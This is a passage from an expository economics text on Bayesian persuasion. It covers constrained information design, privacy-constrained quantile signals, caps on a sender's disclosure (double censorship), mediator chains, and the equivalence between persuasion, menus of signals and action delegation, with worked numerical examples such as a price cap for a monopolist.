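where A is some function of the posterior and a is a number. A could be the receiver's expected utility, for example, if the signal must be worth a certain amount to her. The constraint is linear in the probabilities τ(s) even if A is a curved function of beliefs.

We can put the constraint into the payoff by means of a multiplier t, the rate at which the sender's best payoff would rise if a were lowered slightly. Doval and Skreta (2021), in *Constrained Information Design*, show that the best payoff is

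min over t ≥ 0 of { cav(U + tA)(μ₀) − ta }.

With several constraints, each one adds a term of this kind. The multiplier may be negative if the constraint is an equality.

For any fixed t, the sender can maximise the expected value of U + tA with no more posteriors than there are states. The constrained problem may require more, because those posteriors may violate the constraint. Suppose there are two equally likely states, and a tester gets 1 if the receiver ends up certain of the state and 0 otherwise. A rule requires μ(1 − μ), a measure of her remaining uncertainty, to average at least 1/8. At t = 4, the function U + tA equals 1 at the beliefs 0, 1/2 and 1 and is below 1 elsewhere. The tester should reveal the state half of the time and otherwise say nothing, which meets the rule exactly and gives him an expected payoff of 1/2. With only two posteriors, he would get at most 1/3.

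In general, with N states and K constraints, the sender needs at most N + K posteriors, and a constraint that does not bind adds none. This extends Maël Le Treust and Tristan Tomala's result for a single inequality. In the mean-based case, the corresponding bound is Candogan and Strack's limit of n + 2 means per interval.

The extra posterior is often unnecessary. In Doval and Skreta's version of the courtroom example, the judge has her own source of information but only has time to consult either that source or the prosecutor. The prosecutor must therefore offer an investigation that is worth at least as much to her as her own source. If that source would make her right 80 percent of the time instead of 70, the prosecutor's best response is to raise the posterior at conviction from 0.5, where she is indifferent, to 0.6 and keep the posterior at acquittal at 0. She then convicts half of the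 defendants instead of 60 percent.

A limit on the flow of information has the opposite effect. In *Persuasion with limited communication capacity* (2017), Le Treust and Tomala study a sender who faces a long series of identical problems and communicates through a noisy channel. As the series grows, the channel's effect comes to depend only on its capacity, which restricts how much the messages can reduce the receiver's *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Without this limit, the prosecutor's best investigation reduces the judge's entropy from 0.88 to 0.60 bits per case. If the channel can carry only 0.1 bits per case, the best posteriors are 0.5 and about 0.16, and the judge convicts about 42 percent of defendants. She is still indifferent when she convicts, but she is no longer certain of innocence when she acquits, because removing her last doubts would use a lot of capacity for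 a small change in belief.

In the outside-option model, guaranteeing the receiver a certain expected payoff gives the problem we have already solved, with the multiplier t as the weight ρ on the receiver's welfare. In the running example, a guarantee of 0.141 makes a selfish sender choose the same cutoff, 0.424, as a sender with ρ = 1. Since g is log-concave, upper censorship remains optimal for any guarantee below 0.15, the receiver's payoff from full disclosure. The informativeness minimum H₀ is more demanding than such a guarantee because it protects the receiver at every possible outside option r, with a separate linear constraint for each r.

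### Privacy rules

A privacy rule may forbid any message that changes the receiver's belief about a sensitive fact, such as which group a person belongs to. The people about whom any given message is sent must then include each group in the same proportion as the population does.

Philipp Strack and Kai Hao Yang showed in 2024 how to reveal as much as possible under such a rule. The sender can announce a person's rank within his or her own group, which is called the *quantile signal*. Ranks are distributed identically in every group, so a rank reveals nothing about the group. Strack and Yang prove that the distributions of posterior means available under the rule are exactly the mean-preserving contractions of the distribution induced by the quantile signal. The rule therefore sets a maximum, H₁, on informativeness.

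Suppose the prior is uniform on [0,1] and there are two equally large groups, one with all the states below 1/2 and the other with all the states above. A person with rank q within a group, measured from 0 to 1, has state q/2 in the first group and 1/2 + q/2 in the second. The posterior mean after q is therefore 1/4 + q/2, and H₁ is uniform between 1/4 and 3/4. With the G of the running example, the tangency condition gives a cutoff of 3/8 and a pool mean of 9/16. The sender reveals ranks in the lowest quarter of each group and pools the rest. His payoff is about 0.503, so the rule removes most of his gain from persuasion.

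This rule is upper censorship of ranks. It keeps group membership private, but it gives some people a lower posterior mean than others whose states are lower. For example, a person with state 0.55 has rank 0.1 and gets a posterior mean of 0.3, while a person with state 0.2 has rank 0.4 and joins the pool, whose mean is 0.5625.

If the sender's payoff depends on more than the mean, no single signal is the most informative. The sender can pair one group's ranks with another's in a different order, and the resulting *reordered* quantile signals may reveal different information. Strack and Yang find the best signal by combining concavification with optimal transport, a method for matching two populations. *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling* (2026) extends their result to a sender who adds information to an existing public signal.

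Weaker privacy rules let a signal reveal some information about the sensitive fact. The frontier is the set of most informative permitted signals, and *Privacy Structure and Blackwell Frontier* (2025) shows that a signal satisfies such a rule exactly when some signal on the frontier is at least as informative. In *Privacy-Constrained Signals* (2025), the frontier consists of signals that reveal a permitted amount about the sensitive fact and then add a reordered quantile signal. The sender then also has to optimise over the frontier.

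### Which limits preserve the form of the solution?

Price functions still work when any mixture of two permitted distributions is also permitted. Bounds on informativeness and constraints on averages meet this condition. With an upper bound on informativeness, we average p over H₁ instead of F, and with a welfare guarantee, p must lie on or above u plus the multiplier term. A cap on the number of messages does not meet the condition, because a mixture of two signals with two messages each can have four posterior means. A convex function on or above u bounds the payoff from every signal, so in the running example its average is at least 0.526, which is too high to prove that 0.524 is the best payoff with two messages. Requiring monotonicity causes the same difficulty.

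With an S-shaped payoff, the sender still reveals low states and pools high ones under a maximum on informativeness, though he may censor a rank or a test result instead of the state. He also does so under a welfare guarantee if g is log-concave. A minimum on informativeness preserves the revealed region at the bottom but can break up the pool above it. A cap on the number of messages preserves the pool but replaces exact disclosure below it with coarse grades.

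## Can a designer who wants information gain by restricting the sender?

A legislature can bar a prosecutor from using certain kinds of evidence, a regulator can tell a firm which safety test to run, and a company can limit the data it gives its consultants. But they cannot easily force the prosecutor, the firm or the consultants to pass on everything they find. *Delegated Information Provision* (Bilotta, Carnehl and Preusser, 2026) studies what a designer can achieve if she can only limit how much the sender may reveal. Bilotta, Carnehl and Preusser prove that if the sender's payoff is S-shaped and he would reveal anything when left free, some restriction gives the designer a higher payoff than leaving him free.

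### A cap that the sender can undercut

The designer's payoff is a strictly convex function w(m) of the posterior mean m, so she prefers more informative signals. She may be a third party or the receiver herself, acting in advance. If she is the receiver, w(m) = ∫₀ᵐ G(r) dr, which equals m³ − m⁴/2 in the running example. The sender cares only about acceptance, so u = G.

The designer moves first and chooses a *cap* H₁, the distribution of posterior means under the most informative signal she permits. The sender may use that signal unchanged or *blur* it by merging its messages or randomising between them. He therefore solves the original problem with H₁ in place of the prior F.

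With no cap, the sender uses upper censorship. In the running example, the cutoff is 1/4 and the receiver gets 0.127. This outcome is the benchmark because the designer can always get it by not imposing a cap.

The designer cannot get a signal more informative than upper censorship, because any cap that permitted one would also permit upper censorship, which the sender strictly prefers to every other signal. A less informative signal would not benefit her, because w is convex. She can therefore gain only by inducing a signal that cannot be ranked against upper censorship, one that gives the receiver more information about some states and less about others.

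Many caps that look helpful are not. Suppose the designer permits the sender of the running example to say only whether the state is above or below 1/2. Instead of reporting accurately, the sender does better to say "above" in a third of the cases where the state is below 1/2, as well as whenever it is above. This lowers the mean state after "above" from 3/4 to 5/8 and the receiver's expected payoff from 0.139 to 0.116, which is less than she would get with no cap.

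### Signals the sender would not blur

A signal is *self-enforcing* if the sender would use it unchanged when it is the cap. (Bilotta and colleagues call such signals "incentive compatible".) The designer can limit her search to these signals, because any signal H that the sender chooses under some cap H₁ is self-enforcing. Every contraction of H was already available under H₁, and he preferred H.

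The verification theorem for price functions gives a simple test. The theorem requires the price function p to have the same average under the signal as under the prior. When H is the cap, H also plays the part of the prior, so this condition holds automatically. In the present setting, Bilotta and colleagues show that H is self-enforcing if and only if there is a convex function p with

p(m) ≥ u(m) for every m in [0,1], and p(m) = u(m) for every m in the support of H.

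The true prior F has dropped out of this test. It matters only for feasibility, since H must still be a contraction of F.

Now let u be S-shaped. A convex function on or above u can touch the concave part of u at only one point, so a self-enforcing signal has at most one posterior mean y above the inflection point. If it had two, the sender would merge them. At y, the price function must lie on or above the tangent to u. Follow this tangent downwards from y until it meets u again, at a point x in the convex part:

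u(x) + u′(y)(y − x) = u(y).

The tangent is above u between x and y, so p is too, and no posterior mean can lie there. If one did, the sender would gain by mixing some of those cases into the message with mean y. An informative signal is therefore self-enforcing exactly when, for some x and y linked by this equation, it induces no posterior mean between x and y or above y.

The equation is the tangency condition for upper censorship, except that x is now a posterior mean and need not be a cutoff. In the running example, it becomes x + 2y = 3/2. Announcing whether the state is above or below 1/2 does not satisfy this equation, because the higher posterior mean is y = 3/4, which requires x = 0, but the lower posterior mean is 1/4.

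As y rises, the tangent gets flatter and meets u at a lower x. A designer who wants a more convincing top message must therefore accept a wider gap below it.

### Double censorship

Many self-enforcing signals withhold information unnecessarily. Disclosing nothing, for example, is self-enforcing because it leaves the sender nothing to blur. A self-enforcing signal is *maximal* if no other self-enforcing signal is more informative. Bilotta and colleagues prove that every self-enforcing signal is either maximal or less informative than some maximal one. The designer prefers the maximal signal because w is convex. The sender likes it at least as much as the less informative one, since he could blur the maximal signal into that one but chooses not to.

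We can find the maximal signals by comparing integral curves in the band between no disclosure at the bottom and full disclosure at the top. Let c be the cutoff under upper censorship and y* the mean of its pool. A self-enforcing curve is straight between x and y, where no means occur, and joins the bottom of the band at y.

Suppose first that y is below y*. The upper-censorship curve follows the top of the band up to c, so the other curve cannot be above it there. From y* onwards, both curves follow the bottom of the band. Between c and y*, the upper-censorship curve is a straight line, and a convex curve that is no higher at either end cannot rise above it. The signal is therefore less informative than upper censorship, so it is not maximal.

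If y is above y*, we can rotate the straight piece upwards about its right end, at y, until it touches the top of the band at some state t. The new signal pools all the states above t at the mean y and never mixes them with states below t. To the left of x, the highest convex curve that joins this line follows the top of the band up to some state s and then its tangent from s to x, so the signal reveals the states below s and pools those between s and t at the mean x. The new curve is nowhere below the old one, and the new signal produces no means in the forbidden gap, so it is self-enforcing and at least as informative as the old signal.

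Bilotta and colleagues call the result *double censorship*. The signal

- reveals every state below s,
- pools the states between s and t, at mean x, and
- pools the states above t, at mean y.

With an S-shaped payoff, every maximal signal has this form. The old cutoff c lies between s and t, and upper censorship is the special case s = t = c.

The designer's only remaining choice is t. If she raises t, the top pool shrinks and its mean y rises. The tangency condition then requires a lower x, so s must also fall to bring the middle pool's mean down. She can therefore learn more about high states only by learning less about the states around and below the old cutoff.

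The middle pool works by preventing the sender from separating the states in it. In the running example, suppose the designer wants the top pool to start at 1/3 instead of 1/4, which gives it a mean of 2/3. If the sender could identify a state of 0.3, he would add it to the top pool, because he would gain 0.525 per unit of probability and lose only 0.489 from lowering the pool's mean. The designer prevents this by forbidding him to distinguish 0.3 from any other state below 1/3. Any cases he adds to the top pool then have an average state of 1/6. For the first few he adds, the gain and the loss are both 0.667 per unit of probability, and adding more would make him worse off.

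### Why some cap always helps

Start from upper censorship and raise the bottom of the top pool from c to c + ε, where ε is small. Ignore the middle pool for the moment, as if the sender now revealed the states between c and c + ε. The calculation that gave the sender's best cutoff also gives the effect on the designer, with w in place of u. To first order, her payoff changes by

ε f(c) [w(c) + w′(y)(y − c) − w(y)].

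The corresponding bracket is zero for the sender, because c is his best cutoff. It is positive for the designer, because w is strictly convex and so lies above its tangents, which gives w(c) > w(y) − w′(y)(y − c). Her gain is therefore proportional to ε.

The sender will accept the smaller top pool only if there is also a middle pool, which loses the designer some information. But when t is close to c, so are x and s, and the width of the middle pool is proportional to ε. The probability that the state is in this pool is then at most of order ε, and so is the distance from any such state to the pool's mean. Since w has a bounded slope, pooling changes the designer's payoff in each of these states by at most order ε. Her total loss is therefore at most of order ε², and the gain exceeds it if ε is small enough.

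In the running example, raising the bottom of the top pool from 0.25 to 0.30 would by itself raise the receiver's payoff by about 0.0048. To make the sender comply, the designer has to pool the states between 0.1 and 0.3, which lowers the receiver's payoff by about 0.0003.

The proof requires the sender to reveal something when he is unrestricted. If upper censorship has a cutoff of 0, he reveals nothing, and no cap can change this because a cap only removes alternatives and always leaves him the option of revealing nothing. Bilotta and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that g(m)m > G(m) at the prior mean m, so that he would gain by revealing the lowest states. The running example satisfies this condition, with g(m)m = 0.75 and G(m) = 0.5.

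They also assume that the prior has a positive density. If the state could take only the values 1/6 and 2/3, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3, the sender in the running example would choose to reveal it, so no cap could make the sender provide more information.

### The best cap in the running example

With a uniform prior, the mean of the top pool is y = (1 + t)/2 and the mean of the middle pool is x = (s + t)/2. Combining these with x + 2y = 3/2 gives

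x = 1/2 − t and s = 1 − 3t.

The designer can raise t from 1/4, which gives upper censorship, to 1/3, where s reaches 0 and no lower states are left to add to the middle pool. The receiver's payoff increases with t over this range, so a designer who shares that payoff chooses t = 1/3. The resulting signal has two messages and reveals only whether the state is above or below 1/3.

| Signal | Posterior means of the pools | Sender | Receiver |
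|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 1/2 | 0.500 | 0.094 |
| Upper censorship at 1/4 | 5/8 | 0.526 | 0.127 |
| Double censorship at 0.1 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.65 | 0.525 | 0.131 |
| Best cap, split at 1/3 | 1/6 and 2/3 | 0.519 | 0.133 |
| Full disclosure | None | 0.500 | 0.150 |

The best cap recovers just over a quarter of what the receiver loses to censorship. It removes all detail about the lowest quarter of states. The sender was willing to reveal this detail, but it was worth little to the receiver because few receivers have outside options that low, so few would act differently on learning that a bad proposal is terrible.

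The designer only needs to forbid the sender from distinguishing between states below 1/3, and he will choose to pool the high states himself. Bilotta and colleagues show that this works for every double censorship signal. The cap can pool the middle interval and permit everything else.

A rule that looks quite different can produce the same outcome. In one of their illustrations, a legislator requires a prosecutor to describe a defendant as innocent, somewhat guilty or very guilty, with each label covering a third of a uniform range of states. The prosecutor is allowed to merge the two guilty labels. If his payoff is the G of the running example, merging them is optimal for him and leaves the judge with posterior means of 1/6 and 2/3.

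The effect of a cap depends on where it removes detail. If the designer only limits the sender to two messages and lets him choose them, the sender splits the states at 0.211 and the receiver's expected payoff is 0.122, less than with no restriction. The privacy rule for two equal groups, which lets the sender announce only a person's rank within a group, is also a cap of this kind, and it lowers the receiver's payoff to about 0.103.

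A designer who also cares about the sender would still impose a cap. Bilotta and colleagues show that full freedom is never optimal for a designer who maximises a weighted sum of the two payoffs with some weight on the receiver. The sender starts at his own optimum, so a slight departure from it lowers his payoff very little. In the running example, a designer who weights the two payoffs equally sets t at about 0.29 instead of 1/3.

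### What the designer has to know

Under the best cap, the sender is only just willing to reveal everything it allows, so a designer who misjudges his incentives can harm the receiver. Suppose the designer restricts him to saying whether the state is above or below 1/3, but every outside option is 0.1 lower than she thought. The receiver is now easier to persuade, and the mean of 2/3 conveyed by a truthful "above" is higher than the sender needs. He does best by also saying "above" in about 86 percent of the cases where the state is below 1/3. The receiver's expected payoff is then about 0.155, compared with 0.167 if the designer had not restricted the sender and 0.151 with no information.

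The designer avoids this risk by setting no cap, because the sender then adapts his signal to the receivers he actually faces. The theorem shows that some cap is better than none when she knows F and G, but not that a cap based on rough estimates is worth trying.

The model also assumes that the designer can't detect or punish blurring. If she could, she would demand full disclosure. She must also be able to enforce the cap, which is easier if she controls access to the data than if she has to stop an informed sender from saying what he knows. A principal might instead pay for information. *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* (2026) studies a principal who uses transfers to motivate an agent when she can't observe how he acquires information.

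### A receiver without private information

Ichihashi's *Limiting Sender's Information in Bayesian Persuasion* (2019) studies a designer who limits what the sender can learn. The receiver has two actions and no private information, so the sender knows which beliefs would persuade her. If the sender prefers the same action in every state, no such limit can raise the receiver's payoff.

To see why, suppose she does better under some cap than with no information. She must then strictly prefer to accept after one message and to reject after the other. The sender could send the "accept" message in a few of the cases where he was supposed to send "reject", and she would still accept. He would therefore keep adding such cases until her gain disappeared.

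The car dealer's case differs from the running example because his customer has a known outside option of 3/4. When she buys, her posterior mean is always 3/4, and a cap cannot make him raise it, since a higher mean would win no extra sales. When outside options vary, a higher mean persuades more receivers, so the sender will accept a smaller top pool with a higher mean if the cap makes the alternative unattractive.

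A cap can help a receiver with no private information if the sender sometimes agrees with her. One of Ichihashi's examples has three equally likely states. Both parties get 0 if the receiver rejects, and the following payoffs if she accepts.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiver | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sender | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Without restrictions, the sender recommends acceptance in states 1 and 2. The receiver is just willing to follow this advice and expects 0, while the sender expects 2/3. Suppose the designer lets the sender learn only whether the state is 1. The sender would still like the receiver to accept in state 2, but he can no longer distinguish it from state 3, and acceptance in both would add nothing to his expected payoff. He therefore reveals whether the state is 1, and each of them expects 1/3, which is the most the receiver could get from any signal. As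 in double censorship, the cap on the sender's information pools the states he would like to hide with worse ones.

Ichihashi also shows how to find the best cap for a receiver with two actions. The method uses a reversed game in which she designs the signal and the sender chooses the action. If her payoff is higher in the reversed game than in the original, the signal she would choose in the reversed game is the best cap. Otherwise she should leave the sender unrestricted.

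For example, suppose the state ω is uniform between −3 and 2, and acceptance is worth ω to a buyer and ω + 2 to a seller, who receives a price of 2 and also cares about the buyer. An unrestricted seller recommends buying whenever ω is above −2, which gives the buyer an expected payoff of 0. In the reversed game, the buyer would like the seller to choose a sale only when ω is above 0. But if she told him only that ω is below 0, he would still choose a sale, because the average of ω + 2 over those states is 1/2. The highest cutoff he would follow is −1. A cap that reveals only whether ω is above −1 therefore raises the buyer's payoff from 0 to 0.3, compared with 0.4 under full disclosure, and lowers the seller's from 1.6 to 1.5.

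These results don't extend to three or more actions in general. But with only two states, Ichihashi proves that no cap can help the receiver, regardless of how many actions she has, if the sender has a unique best signal. Let a and b be the lowest and highest beliefs that this signal induces, and suppose a self-enforcing signal induced some belief q below a. It would also induce some belief above a, because its beliefs average to the prior. The sender could merge these two beliefs into a. Because his payoff at a lies on the concave closure, merging would either raise his payoff or leave it unchanged, and it could be unchanged only if his best signal were not unique. The same argument applies above b. Every self-enforcing signal therefore keeps the receiver's beliefs between a and b, so it is no more informative than the signal the sender would choose freely.

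### Payoffs with two peaks

If the sender's payoff is M-shaped, whether a cap helps depends on what the sender would do without one. For example, if the payoff has equal peaks at 1/3 and 2/3 and the prior is uniform, the sender's best signal induces exactly these two means.

No cap can improve on this. Suppose a self-enforcing signal induced a mean below 1/3. The payoff is still rising there, so a convex price function that touched it at that mean would keep rising and exceed the height of both peaks from 1/3 onwards. It could then touch the payoff only below 1/3, so every mean would be below 1/3, which is impossible because the means average 1/2. The same reasoning excludes means above 2/3. Every self-enforcing signal therefore has its means between the peaks, and the most informative one puts all the probability on the peaks.

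When the peaks are far enough apart, the sender reveals some middle states and pools the states at each end. Bilotta and colleagues show that the designer can then gain by pooling a few states around each cutoff, which makes both outer pools smaller. Their general result requires that the unrestricted sender reveal an interval of states next to a pool, and that his payoff be curved so that a small change in the cap moves the pool's mean. The car dealer's payoff doesn't meet the curvature requirement because it is flat on both sides of a single jump.

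The form of the solution is more robust than the designer's gain. For almost any payoff the sender might have, every maximal signal is provably bi-pooling, so the designer never needs more than two posterior means in any pooled interval.

### Chains of mediators

The designer and the sender can also be seen as two links in a chain. In an organisation, for example, a board informs the chief executive, who informs a team leader, who informs the engineers, and each may blur what they were told. *Bayesian Persuasion with Mediators* (Arieli, Babichenko and Sandomirskiy, 2022) analyses such chains for finitely many states, with payoffs that can depend on the whole belief. The person at the head of the chain commits to a signal, and each mediator then decides how to blur the information they receive.

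With one mediator and two states, the mediator passes on a pair of beliefs unchanged if the chord between them on the mediator's payoff curve never falls below the curve. The head of the chain still concavifies, but may join only pairs of beliefs that pass this test. In one example with a prior of 1/2, the best pair without a mediator is 0.2 and 0.8. The mediator would not pass this pair on unchanged, so the head of the chain induces 0.14 and 0.8 instead. Since the test only removes options, adding one mediator never makes the head of the chain better off.

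Adding a second mediator can make the receiver better informed. Let the prior be 1/2, and suppose that the head of the chain wants the receiver to learn the state. A single mediator would prefer to leave the receiver with a belief of 0.25 two-thirds of the time and certain of state 1 otherwise. Suppose a second mediator likes full disclosure best and gets nothing at a belief of 0.25. The second mediator would respond to the first mediator's preferred signal by blurring that belief further. To avoid this, the first mediator passes everything on, and the second does too. Arieli and colleagues find that such interactions can also require extra messages. In another example with two mediators and two states, the best signal induces three beliefs.

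The example suggests that a designer might discipline the sender without a cap, by adding another self-interested person between the sender and the receiver. But it depends on that person's preferences having just the right shape.

### Opponents and inattentive readers

A cap helps because the designer and the sender both gain from giving the receiver some information. In *Constructive versus toxic argumentation in debates*, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2024) consider two parties competing for an audience's support. An accuser chooses a signal, and a respondent then either adds information (constructive argument) or blurs what the accuser has revealed (toxic argument). The accuser in a toxic debate has the same problem as the designer, since only signals the respondent would not blur survive.

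If one party's gain is always the other's loss, toxic debates reveal nothing. The accuser can secure its payoff from no disclosure by saying nothing, and the respondent can secure its own by blurring everything. If either got more, the other would get less than it can secure, so both get exactly their no-disclosure payoffs. In constructive debates either party can reveal the state, and the same reasoning leads to full disclosure. More generally, Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk show that no disclosure is an equilibrium outcome of a toxic debate whenever no signal makes one party better off without hurting the other. This condition holds for every prior if, for example, both parties are risk averse about their level of support.

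The receiver can also be the one who blurs the information. *Attention Management* (Lipnowski, Mathevet and Wei, 2020) studies a principal who informs an agent and wants the agent to make good decisions, but gives no weight to the effort of paying attention. The agent does weigh that effort and may ignore some of the information, which has the same effect as blurring it. The principal is therefore the designer, and the agent takes the sender's place, with a payoff equal to the value of the decision minus the disutility of attention.

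Lipnowski and colleagues find that giving the agent all the information is always optimal if and only if there is a single issue, which in their model means two states. With more issues, withholding information about some of them can be better because the agent then pays attention to the others. Bilotta and colleagues show that their result covers some of these problems. If the agent's payoff net of attention costs depends only on the posterior mean and is S-shaped, and the agent would pay only partial attention to a complete report, a principal with a strictly convex payoff should withhold some information. In the running example, a report that merged all the states below 1/3 would lead such an agent to learn more about the states that matter most for the decision.

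## Why do persuasion results also solve delegation and screening problems?

Persuasion, delegation and screening can all be written as problems of choosing a convex function. Suppose someone has private information, his *type*, and picks one option from a menu. If his payoff from each option is a straight line in his type, his payoff from the best option is the highest of these lines at each type, which is a convex function. A designer who cannot observe types can therefore only give people payoffs that are convex in their type. In persuasion, each signal also corresponds to a convex function, which lies between the function for no disclosure and the one for full disclosure. *The Economics of Convex Function Intervals* is named after such sets, which contain every convex function that lies between two given boundaries and has slopes within given limits. A method that finds the best function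 in one such set can be used for every problem in which the designer chooses from that set.

### Offering a menu of signals

In the outside-option model, only the receiver knows r. If the sender knew it too, he could use a different signal for each r. With a uniform prior, he would tell nothing to receivers with r below 1/2, and they would accept. He would tell the others only whether the state is above 2r − 1, as in the car dealer's test drive. In the running example, about 81 percent of receivers would then accept, compared with 52.6 percent under the best public signal.

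The sender can't achieve this by asking receivers to report r. A receiver with r = 1/2 expects a payoff of 0 if she answers truthfully. If she claims that r is 3/4, she learns whether the state is above 1/2 and expects 1/8, as much as full disclosure would give her.

With two actions, no menu does better than a single public signal, even if the menu gives receivers a reason to be truthful. Kolotilin, Mylovanov and colleagues (2016) prove this in a draft of *Persuasion of a Privately Informed Receiver*. For any item on the menu, let a be the probability that a receiver who picks it accepts, and let B be the average value of the proposal to her, counting it as zero when she rejects. Her expected payoff is B − ar, a straight line in r, so her payoff U(r) from the best item is convex. U is at least the payoff from no disclosure, because she can ignore what she learns, and at most the payoff from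 full disclosure.

Now set

H(r) = 1 + U′(r),

using the slope to the right of r wherever U has a kink. H never decreases, because U is convex. The bound from full disclosure is the integral test, so H is a mean-preserving contraction of F and some public signal induces it. That signal gives every receiver the same expected payoff as the menu. It also gives the sender the same payoff, because the slope of U at r is −a, so U determines how often each receiver accepts. This remains true if the sender gives some weight to the receiver's welfare.

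For example, suppose the prior is uniform and the sender offers two tests, one that reveals whether the state is above 1/3 and one that reveals whether it is above 2/3. A receiver with r between 1/6 and 1/2 picks the first test, and one with r between 1/2 and 5/6 picks the second. A receiver with r below 1/6 accepts without a test, and one with r above 5/6 rejects. The slope of U rises by 1/3 at 1/6, 1/2 and 5/6, so the equivalent public signal reveals which third of [0,1] contains the state and induces these three posterior means with equal probability.

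In an earlier draft, Kolotilin, Li and colleagues (2015) ask whether a government should tell different consumers different things about the health risks of smoking. In their model, a single information campaign for everyone can achieve whatever the government could achieve by letting consumers choose among several.

The equivalence means that each receiver accepts as often under the public signal as under the menu, but not necessarily in the same states. Kolotilin and colleagues show that a public signal can reproduce a menu's outcome state by state only if, in every state, receivers with higher r are no more likely to accept. Every menu meets this condition if there are two states and two actions. With more states, a menu may violate it, and then the equivalence can fail for a sender whose payoff from acceptance depends on the state in some other way.

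### When a menu is worth more

A menu can help when there are three actions. Suppose a customer can buy nothing, a basic product or a premium one, and the seller earns a commission only on premium sales. Quality is uniform on [0,1]. Half of the customers are eager. They buy the basic product if their posterior mean is at least 0.4 and the premium one if it is at least 0.7. For the other half, who are reluctant, these thresholds are 0.5 and 0.8. For both groups, the gain from each step up is the posterior mean minus the threshold for that step.

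The best public signal reveals whether quality is above 0.6. The posterior mean is then 0.8 with probability 0.4, and everyone buys premium. Now suppose the seller offers a choice between two reports:

- Report A says whether quality is above 0.56, between 0.4 and 0.5, or neither.
- Report B says whether quality is above 0.6, between 0.56 and 0.6, or below 0.56.

Eager customers pick A because it lets them buy the basic product when quality is between 0.4 and 0.5. That is worth 0.005 to them, slightly more than the 0.0048 they lose by buying premium when quality is between 0.56 and 0.6. Reluctant customers are indifferent between the reports and pick B. Eager customers now buy premium 44 percent of the time and reluctant customers still 40 percent, so average premium sales rise from 40 to 42 percent.

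This example follows a construction by Kolotilin and colleagues. It works because a customer with two thresholds may give up useful information about one to learn more about the other. A customer with only two actions has one threshold, so the sender cannot offer her this trade.

A menu can also help when receivers disagree about which states are good. In an example from the 2015 draft, a product has two features, each good or bad with equal probability, and there are three equally large groups of customers. The first group buys only if sure that the first feature is good, the second only if sure that the second feature is good, and the third unless it is more than 75 percent sure that both are good. If each customer can learn about at most one feature, two-thirds of customers buy on average. A public signal could sell as much to the first two groups only by revealing both features, but then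 the third group would not buy when both are good.

### Limiting an agent's actions

In *action delegation*, an agent already has the relevant information, and a principal limits what he may do with it. A regulator may cap a firm's prices, for example. The principal wants to benefit from the agent's knowledge, but their interests differ and she cannot pay him. She therefore commits to a set of permitted actions and lets him choose from it. (The designer in the previous section delegated the supply of information instead, and the equivalences below do not apply to her problem.)

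The courtroom example also has a delegation version. Suppose the judge knows which 70 of 100 defendants are innocent, but the prosecutor can restrict how many she acquits. If he permits only 0, 40 or 100 acquittals, her best options are to acquit 40 innocent people and convict the other 30 along with the guilty, or to acquit everyone and free 30 guilty people. Both involve 30 mistakes, so by our tie-breaking convention she acquits 40 and convicts 60. The prosecutor achieved the same conviction rate by controlling her information.

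In *Persuasion Meets Delegation*, Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk (2025) prove that persuasion and delegation problems are equivalent under standard assumptions about the agent's preferences. In a 2019 draft with the same title, they connect the problems through menus of cutoff tests. Kleiner, Moldovanu and Strack (2021) established a slightly different equivalence.

Let D be the set of cutoffs on a menu. It always contains 0 and 1, because a receiver can accept or reject without a test. A receiver who picks cutoff t accepts when the state is above t. A public signal that reveals every state in D and pools the states in each gap leads every receiver to the same choices. But we can also treat t as an action and the receiver as an agent with private type r. With a uniform prior, the agent's payoff from t is

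∫ₜ¹ (ω − r) dω = (1 − r)²/2 − (t − r)²/2,

so the agent wants t to be as close as possible to r. The sender's payoff is the probability of acceptance, 1 − t, so he becomes a principal who wants t to be low. The same construction works if we replace ω − r with any continuous function that increases in ω and decreases in r. States in one problem become actions in the other.

| Persuasion | Action delegation |
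|---|---|
| State ω | Possible action |
| Receiver's outside option r | Agent's private type |
| Interval of revealed states | Interval of permitted actions |
| Pooled interval | Gap in the permitted actions |
| Mean of a pool | Type that is indifferent between the two ends of the gap |
| Full disclosure | Full discretion |
| Upper censorship | Cap, plus the highest action |
| Lower censorship | Floor, plus the lowest action |

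In the running example, the best cutoff is 1/4, so the principal should permit every action up to 1/4, and also action 1. Agents with r below 1/4 choose r, those between 1/4 and 5/8 choose 1/4, and the rest choose 1. The principal's expected payoff is 0.526, as before.

The tangency condition also has a counterpart in the delegation problem. If the principal lowers the cap slightly, she gains from the 52.7 percent of agents who choose it. But the type that is indifferent between the cap and action 1 also falls, so more agents choose action 1. Per unit change in the cap, she loses g(5/8) × 1/2 × 3/4 from this, which is also 0.527.

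Requiring both extreme actions to be permitted has no effect if we extend the range of actions until nobody would choose the extremes. Upper censorship then corresponds to a cap on actions, and lower censorship to a floor. Permitting only moderate actions corresponds to revealing moderate states and pooling those at each end separately. Forbidding only actions in the middle corresponds to pooling the middle states and revealing the rest. Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk translate price functions to derive, under weaker assumptions, known conditions for permitting a single interval of actions. They also derive new conditions for leaving a gap.

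The equivalence matches one problem with a different one, so restricting information and restricting actions can still affect the same agent differently. Suppose the state is uniform on [0, 1] and the agent wants his action to match it. If he learns only whether the state is above 1/3, he chooses 1/6 below that cutoff and 2/3 above it. If he knows the state but may choose only 1/6 or 2/3, he switches from 1/6 to 2/3 at 5/12 instead of 1/3.

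### Price caps

Kolotilin and Zapechelnyuk apply the equivalence to a monopolist who faces demand 1 − t at price t and privately knows his unit cost r. His favourite price is (1 + r)/2. A regulator wants to maximise profit plus consumer surplus, and can restrict his prices but cannot subsidise him. He can always shut down, which is the same as charging a price of 1. In the equivalent persuasion problem, the state is a price, uniform on [0,1], and the sender's payoff is

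u(m) = ∫₀^(2m−1) (m − r) g(r) dr,

or 0 if m is below 1/2. If the density of costs has a single peak inside the interval, u is S-shaped. Upper censorship is then optimal, so the regulator should set a price cap.

If costs have the density g(r) = 6r(1 − r), the tangency condition gives a cap of 7/11, or about 0.64. About 18 percent of monopolists have costs below 3/11 and choose a price below the cap. Those with costs between 3/11 and 7/11 charge the cap, and the remaining 30 percent shut down.

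If the regulator could force the monopolist to operate at a loss, the best cap would fall to 0.5, the average cost, because lowering the cap would push prices further below some firms' costs without driving any of them out of the market.

### Better outside options

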